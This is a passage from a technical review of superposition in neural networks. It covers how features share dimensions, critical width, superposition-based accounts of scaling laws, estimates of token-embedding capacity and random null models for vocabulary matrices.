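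Differences between features distort these shapes and, when large enough, replace them with others. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, making one feature rarer lets its neighbours move closer to it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the lowest-loss arrangement switches to two opposite pairs, and the rare feature is not represented. Training often missed the best arrangement in these experiments because gradual adjustments rarely lead from one shape to another, so the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

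The shares in a layer can't add up to more than m. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Let F = WWᵀ, an m-by-m matrix that combines all the feature directions. The denominator of Dᵢ equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, gives

‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ)

Here F⁺ is the inverse of F within the space the directions span. Dividing both sides by wᵢᵀFwᵢ shows that Dᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ, the feature's leverage score. The leverage scores of all features add up to the number of dimensions the directions span, which is at most m.

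### How training divides the dimensions

Because the total is fixed, choosing features means deciding how to divide it among them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice this way and calls each feature's share of a dimension its "capacity". Shi and colleagues show that capacity is the same quantity as feature dimensionality.

If moving a small amount of capacity from one feature to another lowers the loss, the original allocation wasn't optimal. At the optimum, a little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature with a partial share. Taking capacity from a feature with a full dimension would raise the loss by at least λ per unit, and giving a first small share to a dropped feature would lower it by at most λ per unit. The argument assumes only that more capacity never increases the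 loss and that each allowed allocation has some matrix W that produces it.

Features share dimensions when giving a feature more capacity brings diminishing returns, because the network then does better by spreading capacity over several features. If returns increase instead, the network always does better by moving capacity from one of two partly stored features to the other, until one has a full dimension or the other has no capacity.

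Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², a weighted sum of squared features. The network maps the features to m numbers, squares each of them and adds up the results. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the second sum again runs over pairs of different features. The number κ is the average of xᵢ⁴, known as the fourth moment or, for features scaled this way, the kurtosis. It is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. A large κ gives more weight to the first term, which measures how well the network captures each feature, so interference matters less by comparison.

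If κ is 3 or less, the m most important features each get their own dimension and the network drops the rest. If κ is greater than 3, features with an importance vᵢ between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ share dimensions. Features above that range each get a full dimension, and the network drops those below it.

If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, κ is 1.8/p, so sharing begins once p falls below 0.6. At p = 0.1, the most important feature that shares is at most 8.5 times as important as the least important one that shares. At p = 0.01, the limit is about 90 times.

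The threshold of 3 applies to this loss. Scherlis and colleagues also trained the network of Elhage and colleagues with six features in three dimensions. Over a large range of conditions, the feature they varied got close to 1/2 of a dimension, whereas in their own quadratic model its fraction changed gradually from 0 to 1. A feature could share its dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, which never happened in the quadratic model.

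### What a full layer leaves open

Ivanov and colleagues tested whether a trained network uses all of its available dimensions. They trained the network of Elhage and colleagues 3,200 times with 1,024 equally important features, varying the width m from 16 to 512 and the share of zero values from 0 to 99 percent. The feature dimensionalities summed to close to m throughout, falling slightly short when features were very rare.

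A total close to m means that the features use nearly all the available dimensions, but it doesn't determine how many features there are. Twenty features with a share of 1 each fully use 20 dimensions, as do 40 with a share of 1/2 or 160 with a share of 1/8. Scherlis and colleagues prove that for any list of shares between 0 and 1 that adds up to m, there is a matrix that produces those shares.

Random directions would come close to the maximum in some of these runs. The squared overlap of two random unit-length directions averages 1/m, so each feature's share is about m/(m + n − 1). For 1,024 random directions in 16 dimensions, the shares add up to about 15.8. In 512 dimensions, they add up to only about 342, so a total near 512 shows that training arranged the directions. In a real model with far more features than dimensions, we would expect a nearly full total even if training had not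 arranged them.

Individual shares can mislead too. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the experiments of Elhage and colleagues with 20 dimensions and up to 160 features. He counted features scoring above 0.9 as having their own dimension and those scoring below 0.1 as possibly dropped. With 160 features, each active on one input in a hundred, every feature scored about 0.08, so by the score alone, the network might have dropped all of them.

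However, the feature directions had an average squared length of about 1.40, whereas a feature with its own dimension has a squared length of 1. The network also rebuilt its inputs with low error. Bal describes this as a third way of sharing, in which every feature overlaps slightly with very many others. He leaves open whether anyone had described it before.

Part of the surprise comes from the formula. Bal's paper prints ‖wᵢ‖² in the numerator, where the definition of Elhage and colleagues amounts to ‖wᵢ‖⁴. He appears to have used the printed version for his results, since he reports that all 160 features have a dedicated dimension when the inputs are dense. Their scores would have to total at least 144, but the standard scores in that layer can't total more than 20. With the standard definition, the score of 0.08 becomes about 0.11, just above his cut-off.

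The cut-off is still poor, because the shares of 160 features in 20 dimensions can't average more than 0.125. Random directions with a squared length of 1.40 would also score 0.08 on the printed formula, so the overlaps here look about the same as chance would produce, at least by this measure. A fixed cut-off on shares gets harder to use as n/m grows, and it needs a check on the lengths of the directions.

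### From partial to full representation

The polygons come from networks in which a handful of features share a few dimensions. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore trained the same kind of network at a much larger scale, with n = 10,000 equally important features and an average of k = 50 active at a time. Each active feature had a random strength between 0 and 2.

They counted features by the lengths of their directions. If sᵢ is the length of wᵢ, the effective number of represented features is the participation ratio

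r = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴

If 100 directions have the same length and the rest have length zero, r is exactly 100. If the nonzero lengths differ, r is a soft count. For example, with 100 directions of squared length 1 and another 900 of squared length 0.1, r is about 331.

In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the others had directions of almost no length. All features were equally frequent and equally important, so nothing in the data determined which ones training dropped. As the width grew, more features had directions of substantial length, until every feature's direction was about the same length. The researchers define the critical width m* as the smallest width at which all the lengths are about equal. The fraction r/n rises continuously to 1, whereas the smaller networks switched abruptly between shapes.

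At every width, even the narrow ones, the networks stored more features (r) than they had dimensions (m). The ratio r/m was highest around the transition. Finding more features than dimensions in a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer has room for all the features in its data.

The critical width follows from comparing two costs. A feature that occurs with probability p adds an error of about 4p/3 if the network drops it. If the network stores it along with all the others, the interference adds roughly

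(2p/3) × (k/m) × log(n/k)

This estimate treats the overlaps as those of random directions and the total interference as a bell curve. Both costs are proportional to p, so comparing them leaves only k, m and n. Storing every feature becomes worthwhile when m reaches the order of

k·log(n/k)

The critical widths in the trained networks followed this rule as k varied. With natural logarithms and the constant set to 1, the rule gives 265 dimensions for 10,000 features with 50 active. The actual constant is of order 1 and depends on how feature strengths vary.

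Below the critical width, most of the error comes from dropped features, so the loss is roughly proportional to k and adding dimensions reduces it only slowly. Above it, the error comes from interference, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/m and grows roughly with k². Guo, Liu and Gore see some support for their results in real models, including from an experiment that trained narrow copies of a language model.

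The critical width grows at the same rate as the compressed-sensing bound, although the network reads each feature with only one dot product and a ReLU. The bound concerns what a decoder can recover, while the critical width is the point where storing every feature lowers the average loss. The hypothetical layer of 4,096 dimensions with a million features would be well above the critical width, and so would represent all of them, if the features were equally common, equally important and independent.

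The rule also roughly fits Bal's network with 160 features. An average of 1.6 are active at a time, which puts the critical width at about seven, and the network represented all of them in 20 dimensions. Another of his networks had 32 features, also with an average of 1.6 active, and eight dimensions. The rule gives a critical width of only about five for this network, but each feature was 10 percent less important than the one before, and the trained network did not represent the ten least important. The formula is meant for large networks, so it is not precise at these sizes, but a layer wide enough for equally important features can still leave out unimportant ones.

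Unequal frequencies also raise the critical width. Guo, Liu and Gore gave the feature at rank i a frequency proportional to 1/i^ε and kept an average of ten features active. As ε grew, the network needed more width to represent every feature, because it stored the most frequent features first and the rarest last. The loss still fell. Frequent features took up more dimensions, as measured by their leverage scores, and had less interference, while features too rare to affect the loss much took up fewer.

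Among the represented features, frequent ones had slightly shorter directions than rare ones, because their readings needed less correction for interference. Length can therefore be used to separate represented features from dropped ones, but not to rank the represented features by how much capacity they get.

The study covers only moderate inequality in feature frequency. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.2, a value the researchers use for several results, the most common feature is about six times as frequent as the rarest. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, which would make the factor about 10,000. If the frequencies of a language model's features vary as much as those of words, many features could be too rare to be worth storing, even at widths where the formula for equally frequent features predicts that all of them are represented.

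### Features that occur together

Most of these experiments draw each feature independently, but features in text depend on each other. Elhage and colleagues tried two simple kinds of dependence. In one, a pair of features was always active together, with independent strengths, and in the other, the two were never active together.

With four features and two dimensions, training placed features that occur together at right angles, so they didn't interfere. It placed features that never occur together in opposite directions, where their overlap did no harm. A larger network, with two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, also tended to separate features that occur together. Directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, and almost all the overlaps were between groups. The formulas for random directions would overestimate interference in such a layer, since features that are active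 together interfere least.

The pattern changes when there are too few dimensions to keep related features apart. With three pairs of related features in two dimensions, the features in each pair ended up side by side. Pairs began to merge when the features were active on more than about 5 percent of inputs, and at roughly 25 to 50 percent all three pairs had merged. Each merged pair shared a single direction, which carried the sum of the two features but lost their difference.

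How many features such a layer stores depends on the tolerance. Suppose a decoder gets the exact sum of two merged features that are active on the same quarter of inputs. Its best guess for each is half the sum, which gives an R² of about 0.85. Both features count as stored if the tolerance is 0.2, and neither does if it is 0.1. If two features always have equal values, one dimension is enough to read both perfectly, even with a linear decoder. In such cases, the number of features listed is a poor guide to the width the layer needs.

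The helpful overlaps that Prieto and colleagues found arise from richer correlations. Shi and colleagues report that, under a tight bottleneck or with a training penalty on large weights, the networks formed clusters and circles that resemble structures in language models, such as the ring of months. The critical-width formula doesn't describe this kind of sharing because it assumes that overlaps act as random noise. Guo, Liu and Gore extended their analysis to correlated features, but only for cases in which all features are interchangeable. Features in language are not interchangeable, because language has topics and hierarchies.

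### Sharing without a shortage of room

Features can also share neurons when each could have its own. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many dimensions as features. The random starting weights can happen to connect several features most strongly to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep that arrangement in place. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. It is another reason why neurons that respond to several things are weak evidence that a layer is full.

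Stopping training too early can have a similar effect on the measurements. Bal included a control with 20 features in 20 dimensions, so no features needed to share a dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8 percent of features scored as shared when each was active on one input in twenty, and about 82 percent when each was active on one in a hundred. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training examples, so their directions take longer to settle. A language model could contain rare features at a similar stage, and their overlaps would reflect the length of training more than the model's width.

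### From the toy loss to a language model

The toy loss rewards a network for rebuilding every feature on the list, while a language model's training rewards only better predictions of the next token. A language model may therefore keep a property for a few steps and then discard it, or keep a combination of properties that happens to be enough. With the same number of features and dimensions, the quadratic model produced gradual sharing and the model that rebuilds its inputs produced opposite pairs, which shows how much the loss can matter. Guo, Liu and Gore leave open whether their transition also occurs with other losses and architectures.

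A larger obstacle is that the measures can't be calculated without the list of features. Calculating the fraction r/n requires n and the length of every direction. Calculating a feature's dimensionality requires every direction that might overlap with its own, and leaving some out makes the remaining features look less crowded than they are.

Bal tested how well sparse autoencoders recover a network's features when those features are already known. He trained autoencoders with 128 dictionary entries on the activations of the network that had kept 22 of its 32 features in eight dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if its direction and some entry's direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. An autoencoder that used four entries per input recovered all 22 features. One that used 13 entries per input recovered only about 11 percent of them, although it reconstructed the activations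 far more accurately.

Bal then checked whether the matching entries became active when their features were present. In a well-trained autoencoder, two of the 22 matching entries never did. In a degraded one, 17 of the 22 failed, some of them despite an almost perfect match in direction. Bal traces the failures in the good autoencoder to pairs of features that point in opposite directions. Both features can match the same dictionary entry because the matching test ignores the sign, but the entry can only take positive values, so it responds to only one of them.

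## Tests that treat the vocabulary as the list of features

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, but its tokens are all listed. For an open model, anyone can calculate the overlap between every pair of token vectors in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Treating each token as a feature, so that the number of features n equals the vocabulary size V, turns statements about toy models into predictions about real ones.

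*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used output matrices to argue that superposition explains why wider models predict text better. Guha used input matrices to estimate how many nearly perpendicular directions a model has room for.

### A toy model of scaling

A language model's loss on new text falls roughly as a power of the model's size. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause using Elhage and colleagues' network, which compresses a list of feature values and then rebuilds it. Their main experiments had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and a larger set had 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions. Some features appeared more often than others, and each input had one active feature on average.

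The experimenters controlled superposition with weight decay, which normally shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Ordinary decay drove the directions of rare features to zero, so the network kept about m features. Negative decay pulled every direction toward length 1, so the network kept all n. The experimenters could therefore make a network of any width represent every feature, whereas the networks of Guo, Liu and Gore did so only above a critical width.

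If a network stores the m most frequent features perfectly and drops the rest, its loss is about

(4/3) Σ pᵢ, where the sum runs over the dropped features

Here pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, and 4/3 is the mean squared strength of an active feature. This loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1).

When the network stores every feature, the loss comes from interference and grows with the squared overlaps between feature directions. Directions spread evenly through an m-dimensional space have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the loss should fall as 1/m for many frequency distributions. In the larger networks, the fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline.

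The rule failed when frequencies were very uneven. For α above about 1.5, the exponent rose with α and stayed close to 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues suggest that roughly the m²/2 most frequent features get well-separated directions, so most of the loss comes from the rarer ones. They acknowledge that they did not solve the toy model and that their account combines approximate arguments with observations of trained networks.

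### Output matrices and losses of open models

To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. They examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 72 billion, Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion, and the four sizes of GPT-2.

No row had zero length in any of these models, and the average length hardly depended on model size. Since V is also much larger than m, the researchers concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The average squared cosine between rows roughly followed 1/m, although the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line to them. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, which is in the range where the toy networks' loss falls as 1/m.

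The toy network minimizes squared error, whereas a language model minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. To connect the two, Liu and colleagues suppose that the final vector has length 1 and points exactly along the correct token's row. Every other token's score is then proportional to the overlap between its row and the correct token's row. If those scores are small, expanding the exponentials in the softmax gives a term proportional to the sum of squared overlaps, and the rest depends little on width. The argument covers only the loss from representing the answer and leaves out any error in working out what the next token should be.

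They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text (WikiText-103, the Pile, C4 and BookCorpus) and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

with one value of C and one exponent a for all models. Each combination of model family and text collection had its own constant L₀, for loss that does not depend on model size. That makes 18 parameters in all. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. As a second check, they took the published relation between loss and parameter count for the Chinchilla models, converted parameters to width, and got 0.88 ± 0.06.

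### What row lengths and overlaps can establish

A row of non-zero length is weaker evidence that a feature is stored in a language model than in the toy network. The toy network's lengths cluster near 0 and 1, so a length near 0 identifies a dropped feature. A language model's rows start at random non-zero values, and the softmax loss slightly changes every token's row at each training step, even if the token is absent from the text. So even a token the model had barely learned would normally have a row of non-zero length.

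The overlaps have little room to go below 1/m. The argument behind the Welch bound shows that the average squared cosine among V directions is at least

(V − m) / (m(V − 1))

For GPT-2 small this minimum is 0.00128 and 1/m is 0.00130, so no training method could have brought the average more than 1.5 percent below 1/m. Shi and colleagues note that the minimum occurs exactly when the directions form a tight frame, which covers the space evenly. A measured average near 1/m therefore shows that the rows cover the space fairly evenly, as random directions do.

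In the toy networks, Liu and colleagues also measured how much the squared overlaps vary. The variance among the more frequent features was usually well below that of random directions, which is evidence that training had arranged the features' directions. For the language models, they report only the average squared overlap.

Another difficulty is that a row of the output matrix is a probe, so it gives only the direction along which the model reads a feature. The toy network also writes each feature along that direction, but a language model with separate input and output matrices need not. Guha compared each token's input and output vectors in several such models and found them largely perpendicular. The overlap between two output rows measures interference only if the final vector points along a token's own output row, as the cross-entropy argument assumes.

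As Shi and colleagues point out, having more than m non-zero directions also doesn't satisfy the recovery condition in the definition of superposition.

### Other sources of an exponent near 1

The loss measurements are more informative, because no theorem requires the exponent to be close to 1. If language models kept only the m most frequent tokens, the loss would fall far more slowly with the token frequencies Liu and colleagues measured. But an exponent of 0.91 could also arise without superposition.

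Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so Liu and colleagues wrote the size-related loss as the sum of a width term and a depth term. They argued that a well-proportioned model balances the two, so the total can still have an exponent near 1. They considered superposition an important mechanism either way.

Two of them returned to the problem a year later. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the loss of a large, well-trained model is

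L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, ℓ is the number of layers, and the coefficients depend on the data and the architecture. They attribute the width term to superposition and the depth term to layers that make similar corrections whose errors average out.

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients. For the Pythia models, they used three parameters to describe how the estimated final losses of the six largest models depend on width and depth. They call this evidence "less strongly conclusive" than the evidence on training time. The Chinchilla data cover more combinations of width and depth and also fit well. In a third family, Farseer, width and depth always increase in proportion, so its data can't separate their effects.

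On this account, superposition causes only part of the size-related loss. The parameter count is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, so minimizing c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ at a fixed parameter count makes the width term twice as large as the depth term. Depth then accounts for a third of the size-related loss. In the Chinchilla models, the parameter count grew as m^2.52, so depth grew roughly as m^0.52. If depth contributes a third of the size-related loss, the total falls with an exponent of about 0.84 in width near that point. This is within the uncertainty of the 0.88 that the earlier paper inferred, so we can't conclude from that figure that width alone is responsible.

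Other theories predict a loss proportional to 1/m without relying on superposition. Liu and colleagues cite one in which many parameters do the same task with independent errors, so adding more averages the errors out. They argue that this theory applies to networks with more parameters than necessary and may be less relevant to language models.

The predicted exponent is also not very precise. *Emergent phases of superposition* found a loss proportional to 1/m above the critical width. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) measured an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 in a related toy network with bottlenecks of 32 to 512 dimensions, and described this as roughly inverse scaling. Over that range, an exponent of 1 reduces the loss 16-fold and an exponent of 1.3 about 37-fold. If both count as agreeing with the prediction, measuring 0.91 is a fairly weak test of it.

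### A bigram model with random embeddings

In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analyse a language model that is simple enough to solve and predicts each token from the one before it. Every token has a fixed random vector of m numbers, where m is the model's width. Training adjusts only an m-by-V matrix, where V is the vocabulary size, that turns this vector into a prediction. Because the vectors are never trained, an effect of width cannot come from the model learning how to pack its embeddings.

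They compare this model with an unrestricted bigram model, which has V² parameters and can learn a separate prediction for every token. They ask how much of the unrestricted model's improvement over an untrained model the narrow model loses. They assume that token frequencies follow a power law and that the next token is equally predictable after every token, meaning that two independent draws of it match with the same probability.

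With plentiful data, token i effectively gets a share of a dimension equal to

hᵢ = pᵢ/(pᵢ + ν)

where ν is the number that makes all the shares add up to m. Frequent tokens get almost a full dimension and rare ones very little, although their random vectors are all similar, because the fit gives more weight to tokens that occur often. The fraction of the improvement lost is Σ pᵢ(1 − hᵢ), which equals mν.

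What happens as the width grows depends on the frequency exponent α:

| Token frequencies | Fraction lost when m is much smaller than V |
|---|---|
| α above 1 | falls as 1/m^(α−1) |
| α = 1 | log(V/m) / log V |
| α below 1 | stays close to 1 until m is a sizeable fraction of V |

Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 in two text collections, WikiText-2 and OpenWebText. Bigram models trained on subsets of these collections closely followed the theory.

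The model shows that a power law in width can arise without any learned arrangement of the embeddings, but it doesn't reproduce the exponent of 0.91. For a vocabulary of 50,257 and α = 1, solving the equation for ν gives a loss of about 52 percent of the improvement at a width of 768 and 45 percent at 1,536, so the exponent is about 0.2. Under a 1/m law, doubling the width would halve the loss. The loss should fall even more slowly for real text, where α is slightly below 1.

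The random embeddings also show that the geometry measured in the output matrices does not determine how loss depends on width. They have non-zero rows, far more tokens than dimensions, and an average squared overlap of about 1/m, so they would count as strong superposition by the criteria Liu and colleagues applied to language models. But the results for α = 1 and α above 1 have the same form as the toy network's loss when it stores only the m most frequent features.

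The difference comes from the decoder. The bigram model decodes its embeddings with a linear map, which can do no better than keeping m features and ignoring the rest, whereas the toy network also has a ReLU and a bias. A language model's softmax is also nonlinear, but overlaps between rows can't show whether it removes interference in the same way.

The two groups interpret the role of word frequencies differently. Enoch and Dohmatob suggest that uneven token frequencies may underlie scaling with both width and training time. Liu and Gore respond to the general view that power laws in the data cause power laws in the loss. They suggest that the exponents depend on the data early in training, while the predicted distributions are still fairly flat, and become fixed as the distributions become peaked. Their response mainly concerns training time, whereas the bigram results describe fully fitted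 models. Enoch and Dohmatob leave learned embeddings and longer contexts to future work, and either could change the width exponent.

### From embedding similarities to a capacity

Guha starts from the input embeddings. For each of 45 models, he calculated the cosine between every pair of token embeddings. In many models the cosines form a narrow peak slightly above zero with a longer tail on the right. The tail contains related tokens, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". He takes the peak to show how much accidental overlap the model tolerates and places its edge at

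ε = μ + 2σ

where μ is the mean cosine and σ is the standard deviation. He calls this a motivated heuristic.

The next step is to find how many directions fit when no overlap exceeds ε. Guha generated sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors in 32 to 4,096 dimensions, adjusted them by computer to reduce their largest overlap, and recorded the result. The formula for random vectors described these sets badly, with an average error of about 975 percent. Replacing the logarithm of the number of directions with the logarithm of directions per dimension cut the error to 7.9 percent. In this form,

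capacity = m · exp(mε²/1.293)

A version with four fitted parameters had an error of 5.4 percent, and Guha used it for his estimates of individual models.

The models fall into two classes. In the first, which includes both gpt-oss models, ε is above 0.2, and Guha gives no capacity estimate because the embeddings are far from perpendicular. In the second, ε is below 0.1, and most estimates lie between about 5 × 10⁵ and 10¹¹.

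| Model | Width (m) | ε | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 4.6 × 10⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 6.4 × 10⁶ |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 4.0 × 10⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 4.4 × 10⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ |

A model with separate input and output matrices needs about two directions for each token in its vocabulary, and Guha treats the remainder as available for other features. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens, which take up 64,000 of its estimated 40 million directions, or 0.16 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a larger vocabulary and a smaller estimated capacity, the share is about 4 percent. A vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, the top of the range that Guha calls typical, would take up more than half of Phi 2's estimated capacity.

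### How far the estimate moves

The choice of two standard deviations strongly affects the result because ε is squared inside an exponential. The next table shows what Guha's four-parameter formula gives for Llama 2 7B with other cut-offs, treating the mean cosine as zero.

| Cut-off | ε | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations | 0.048 | 1.7 million |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.065 | 40 million |
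| 2.5 standard deviations | 0.081 | 1.3 billion |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.097 | 59 billion |

Guha acknowledges this sensitivity. In his example, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 at a width of 8,192 increases the capacity from 2.4 × 10⁸ to 2.0 × 10¹⁴. He considers the absolute values unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models.

Comparisons between models don't look much more reliable. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width and about the same number of parameters, but their estimated capacities differ by a factor of nearly 200 million. Guha attributes the high value for Llama 2 70B to peculiarities of its training or architecture. If such peculiarities can change the estimate that much, a difference between two models' estimates is weak evidence of how many features either can hold.

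The estimate for Llama 2 7B also depends on the choice of formula. The largest set of vectors that Guha adjusted had 32,000 members, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of more than a thousand. His one-parameter and four-parameter formulas fit the measured sets almost equally well, but the one-parameter formula gives about 2.2 billion directions for this model, 54 times as many as the four-parameter formula.

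The method is also inconsistent, because its capacity formula treats ε as the largest overlap between any two directions, but some pairs of embeddings overlap by more than that. If the cosines followed a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of pairs would exceed μ + 2σ, or about 12 million pairs for 32,000 tokens. Guha notes that a formula fitted to random vectors allows only about 277 directions at this ε, far fewer than the vocabulary, and infers that training packs directions much more tightly than chance. The embeddings don't support that inference, because their overlaps don't all stay within ε.

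The result is also not the strict upper bound that Guha describes, because it extrapolates from what one optimization procedure achieved, and better arrangements may exist. It counts only stored directions, not how many features can be active at once. If every overlap is at most 0.065, a simple threshold is guaranteed to read on/off features correctly when up to eight are active. The number that can be read correctly on typical inputs depends on which features occur together, which can't be determined from the embedding matrix.

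### Tied matrices and a shared direction

According to Guha, average cosines well above zero are the clearest evidence that the high-ε models do not use superposition in their embeddings. Nearly all of these models have tied matrices, meaning that they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. He suggests that it is hard for one matrix to do both while keeping its rows nearly perpendicular. Tying can't be the whole explanation, because a few tied models have a low ε and some untied ones have a high ε.

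High cosines can have a simpler cause, a vector shared by all the rows, which does not reduce capacity much. Suppose every row is the sum of this shared vector and an individual part, and the individual parts are perpendicular to the shared vector and nearly perpendicular to one another. The average cosine is 0.2 if the shared vector is half as long as the individual parts, and 0.5 if they are equally long. Garg and colleagues used a construction with a shared vector to show that features can remain readable in such an arrangement.

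In an output matrix, the shared vector changes every cosine between rows but doesn't affect the model's predictions. It adds the same amount to every token's score, and the softmax depends only on differences between scores. In a tied matrix, the shared vector is also part of every input embedding, but later layers can learn to ignore it because it is constant.

Subtracting the average row before calculating cosines would remove this distortion. Guha used the raw rows, so his high-ε class may include models whose embeddings would be well separated if a shared direction were removed. Liu and colleagues also used raw rows, and a shared direction would push their average squared overlap above 1/m, which could explain some of the noise in their data.

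### Tokens as combinations of features

Both studies use tokens to draw conclusions about features. Liu and colleagues call their version a "naive mapping". Guha counts tokens and features separately but assumes that the tolerance he measures in the embeddings also applies to the features in later layers. He defends this assumption on the grounds that every layer reads the residual stream through dot products in the same m-dimensional space. He also says that it is unproven, and that the most direct test would measure overlaps among the model's internal representations, across layers and inputs.

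The assumption that the vocabulary is the list of features is weakest in the middle layers. The embedding of "bank" is the same in every sentence, but a few layers later the activations at that position may depend on whether the text is about rivers or money. Other features, such as "this text is in French", don't correspond to any particular token. Guha himself suggests that the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" may both point partly along a direction for animals. If so, a token's embedding is a mixture of features, and the overlap between two embeddings partly measures what the tokens have in common.

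Liu and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary size may be a lower limit on the number of independent things in language. If so, extra width would keep helping beyond m = V, the point where their token-based account predicts the width-related loss disappears. But a large vocabulary doesn't require a large number of features.

A model with the width and vocabulary of GPT-2 small could describe each token by 768 yes-or-no properties, each with its own dimension, using +1 for yes and −1 for no. There are far more possible patterns than tokens, so every token can have a different one. The resulting matrix has 50,257 rows, one per token, all of the same non-zero length. If the patterns are random, the average squared cosine between rows is about 1/768. Such a matrix passes every geometric test that Liu and colleagues applied to real models, yet it stores 768 features in 768 dimensions with no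 superposition.

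## What chance alone produces when the vocabulary is large

Random sign patterns can pass the geometric tests that researchers have applied to real vocabularies, so passing them does not show that training arranged anything. Interpreting a pass requires a null model. The simplest one draws each token's direction independently and uniformly at random.

The calculations here apply this null model to a matrix the size of GPT-2 small's, with 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions. This section discusses GPT-2's actual weights only where a source has measured them.

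### Average overlap

The argument behind the Welch bound sets a minimum for the average squared cosine between directions. The square root of that average, the root-mean-square cosine, is easier to compare with individual overlaps.

| | Five features in two dimensions | 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 10 | 1.26 billion |
| Root-mean-square cosine, best arrangement | 0.61 | 0.0358 |
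| Root-mean-square cosine, random directions | 0.71 | 0.0361 |
| Most that arrangement can cut from the mean squared cosine | 25% | 1.5% |
| Standard deviation of the mean squared cosine between random sets | 22% | 0.004% |

In the toy layer, the best arrangement is the pentagon, which cuts the average squared overlap by a quarter. But with only ten pairs, random sets differ from one another by almost that much, so the average from a single network is weak evidence. In the larger matrix, random sets hardly differ, so a perfect packing would stand out by nearly 400 standard deviations, even though it would lower the average by only 1.5 percent. However, ordinary relations between words can easily hide a reduction that small. If every token had just four related tokens with a cosine of 0.5, those pairs would raise the average by as much as perfect packing could lower it.

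Real matrices are much further from the random figure than that. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calculated the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in 13 models. For GPT-2 small, the mean was 0.2697 and the standard deviation 0.0537, so the mean squared cosine is about 0.076, 58 times the value for random directions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix at its output, so its raw rows fit poorly with the rough 1/m pattern that Liu, Liu and Gore described across several model families.

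Most of the excess probably comes from a vector shared by all the rows. Subtracting it would bring the mean close to zero and increase the spread to about 0.0537/(1 − 0.27), or 0.074. That is still about twice the 0.036 expected by chance, although some of that spread may arise because tokens contain the shared vector in different proportions. On this rough estimate, GPT-2's token directions overlap more than random ones, even without the shared vector.

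The mean squared cosine also doesn't show which tokens lie close together, because it depends only on how evenly the directions as a group fill the space. With every direction scaled to length 1, let C be the m-by-m table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of coordinates i and j, averaged across all tokens. The mean squared cosine, counting each token's overlap with itself, equals the sum of the squared entries of C.

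*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives an extreme example, a set of directions made of copies of the same perpendicular axes. At GPT-2's width, 65 copies make 49,920 directions, and their average overlap is exactly the minimum possible. But 65 tokens share each axis, so no decoder could tell them apart.

### Trained dictionaries against random controls

Researchers have sometimes taken an average close to the minimum as a sign that training found an efficient geometry. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* tests this by comparing trained matrices with random ones of the same shape. Its measure allows each feature its best linear probe, the one that responds with 1 to its own feature and has the smallest total squared response to all the others. For feature i, this smallest total is 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the feature's leverage score. Adding up the totals and dividing by the minimum possible for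 any n directions in m dimensions gives the ratio

R = m/(n(n − m)) × (Σ 1/hᵢ − n)

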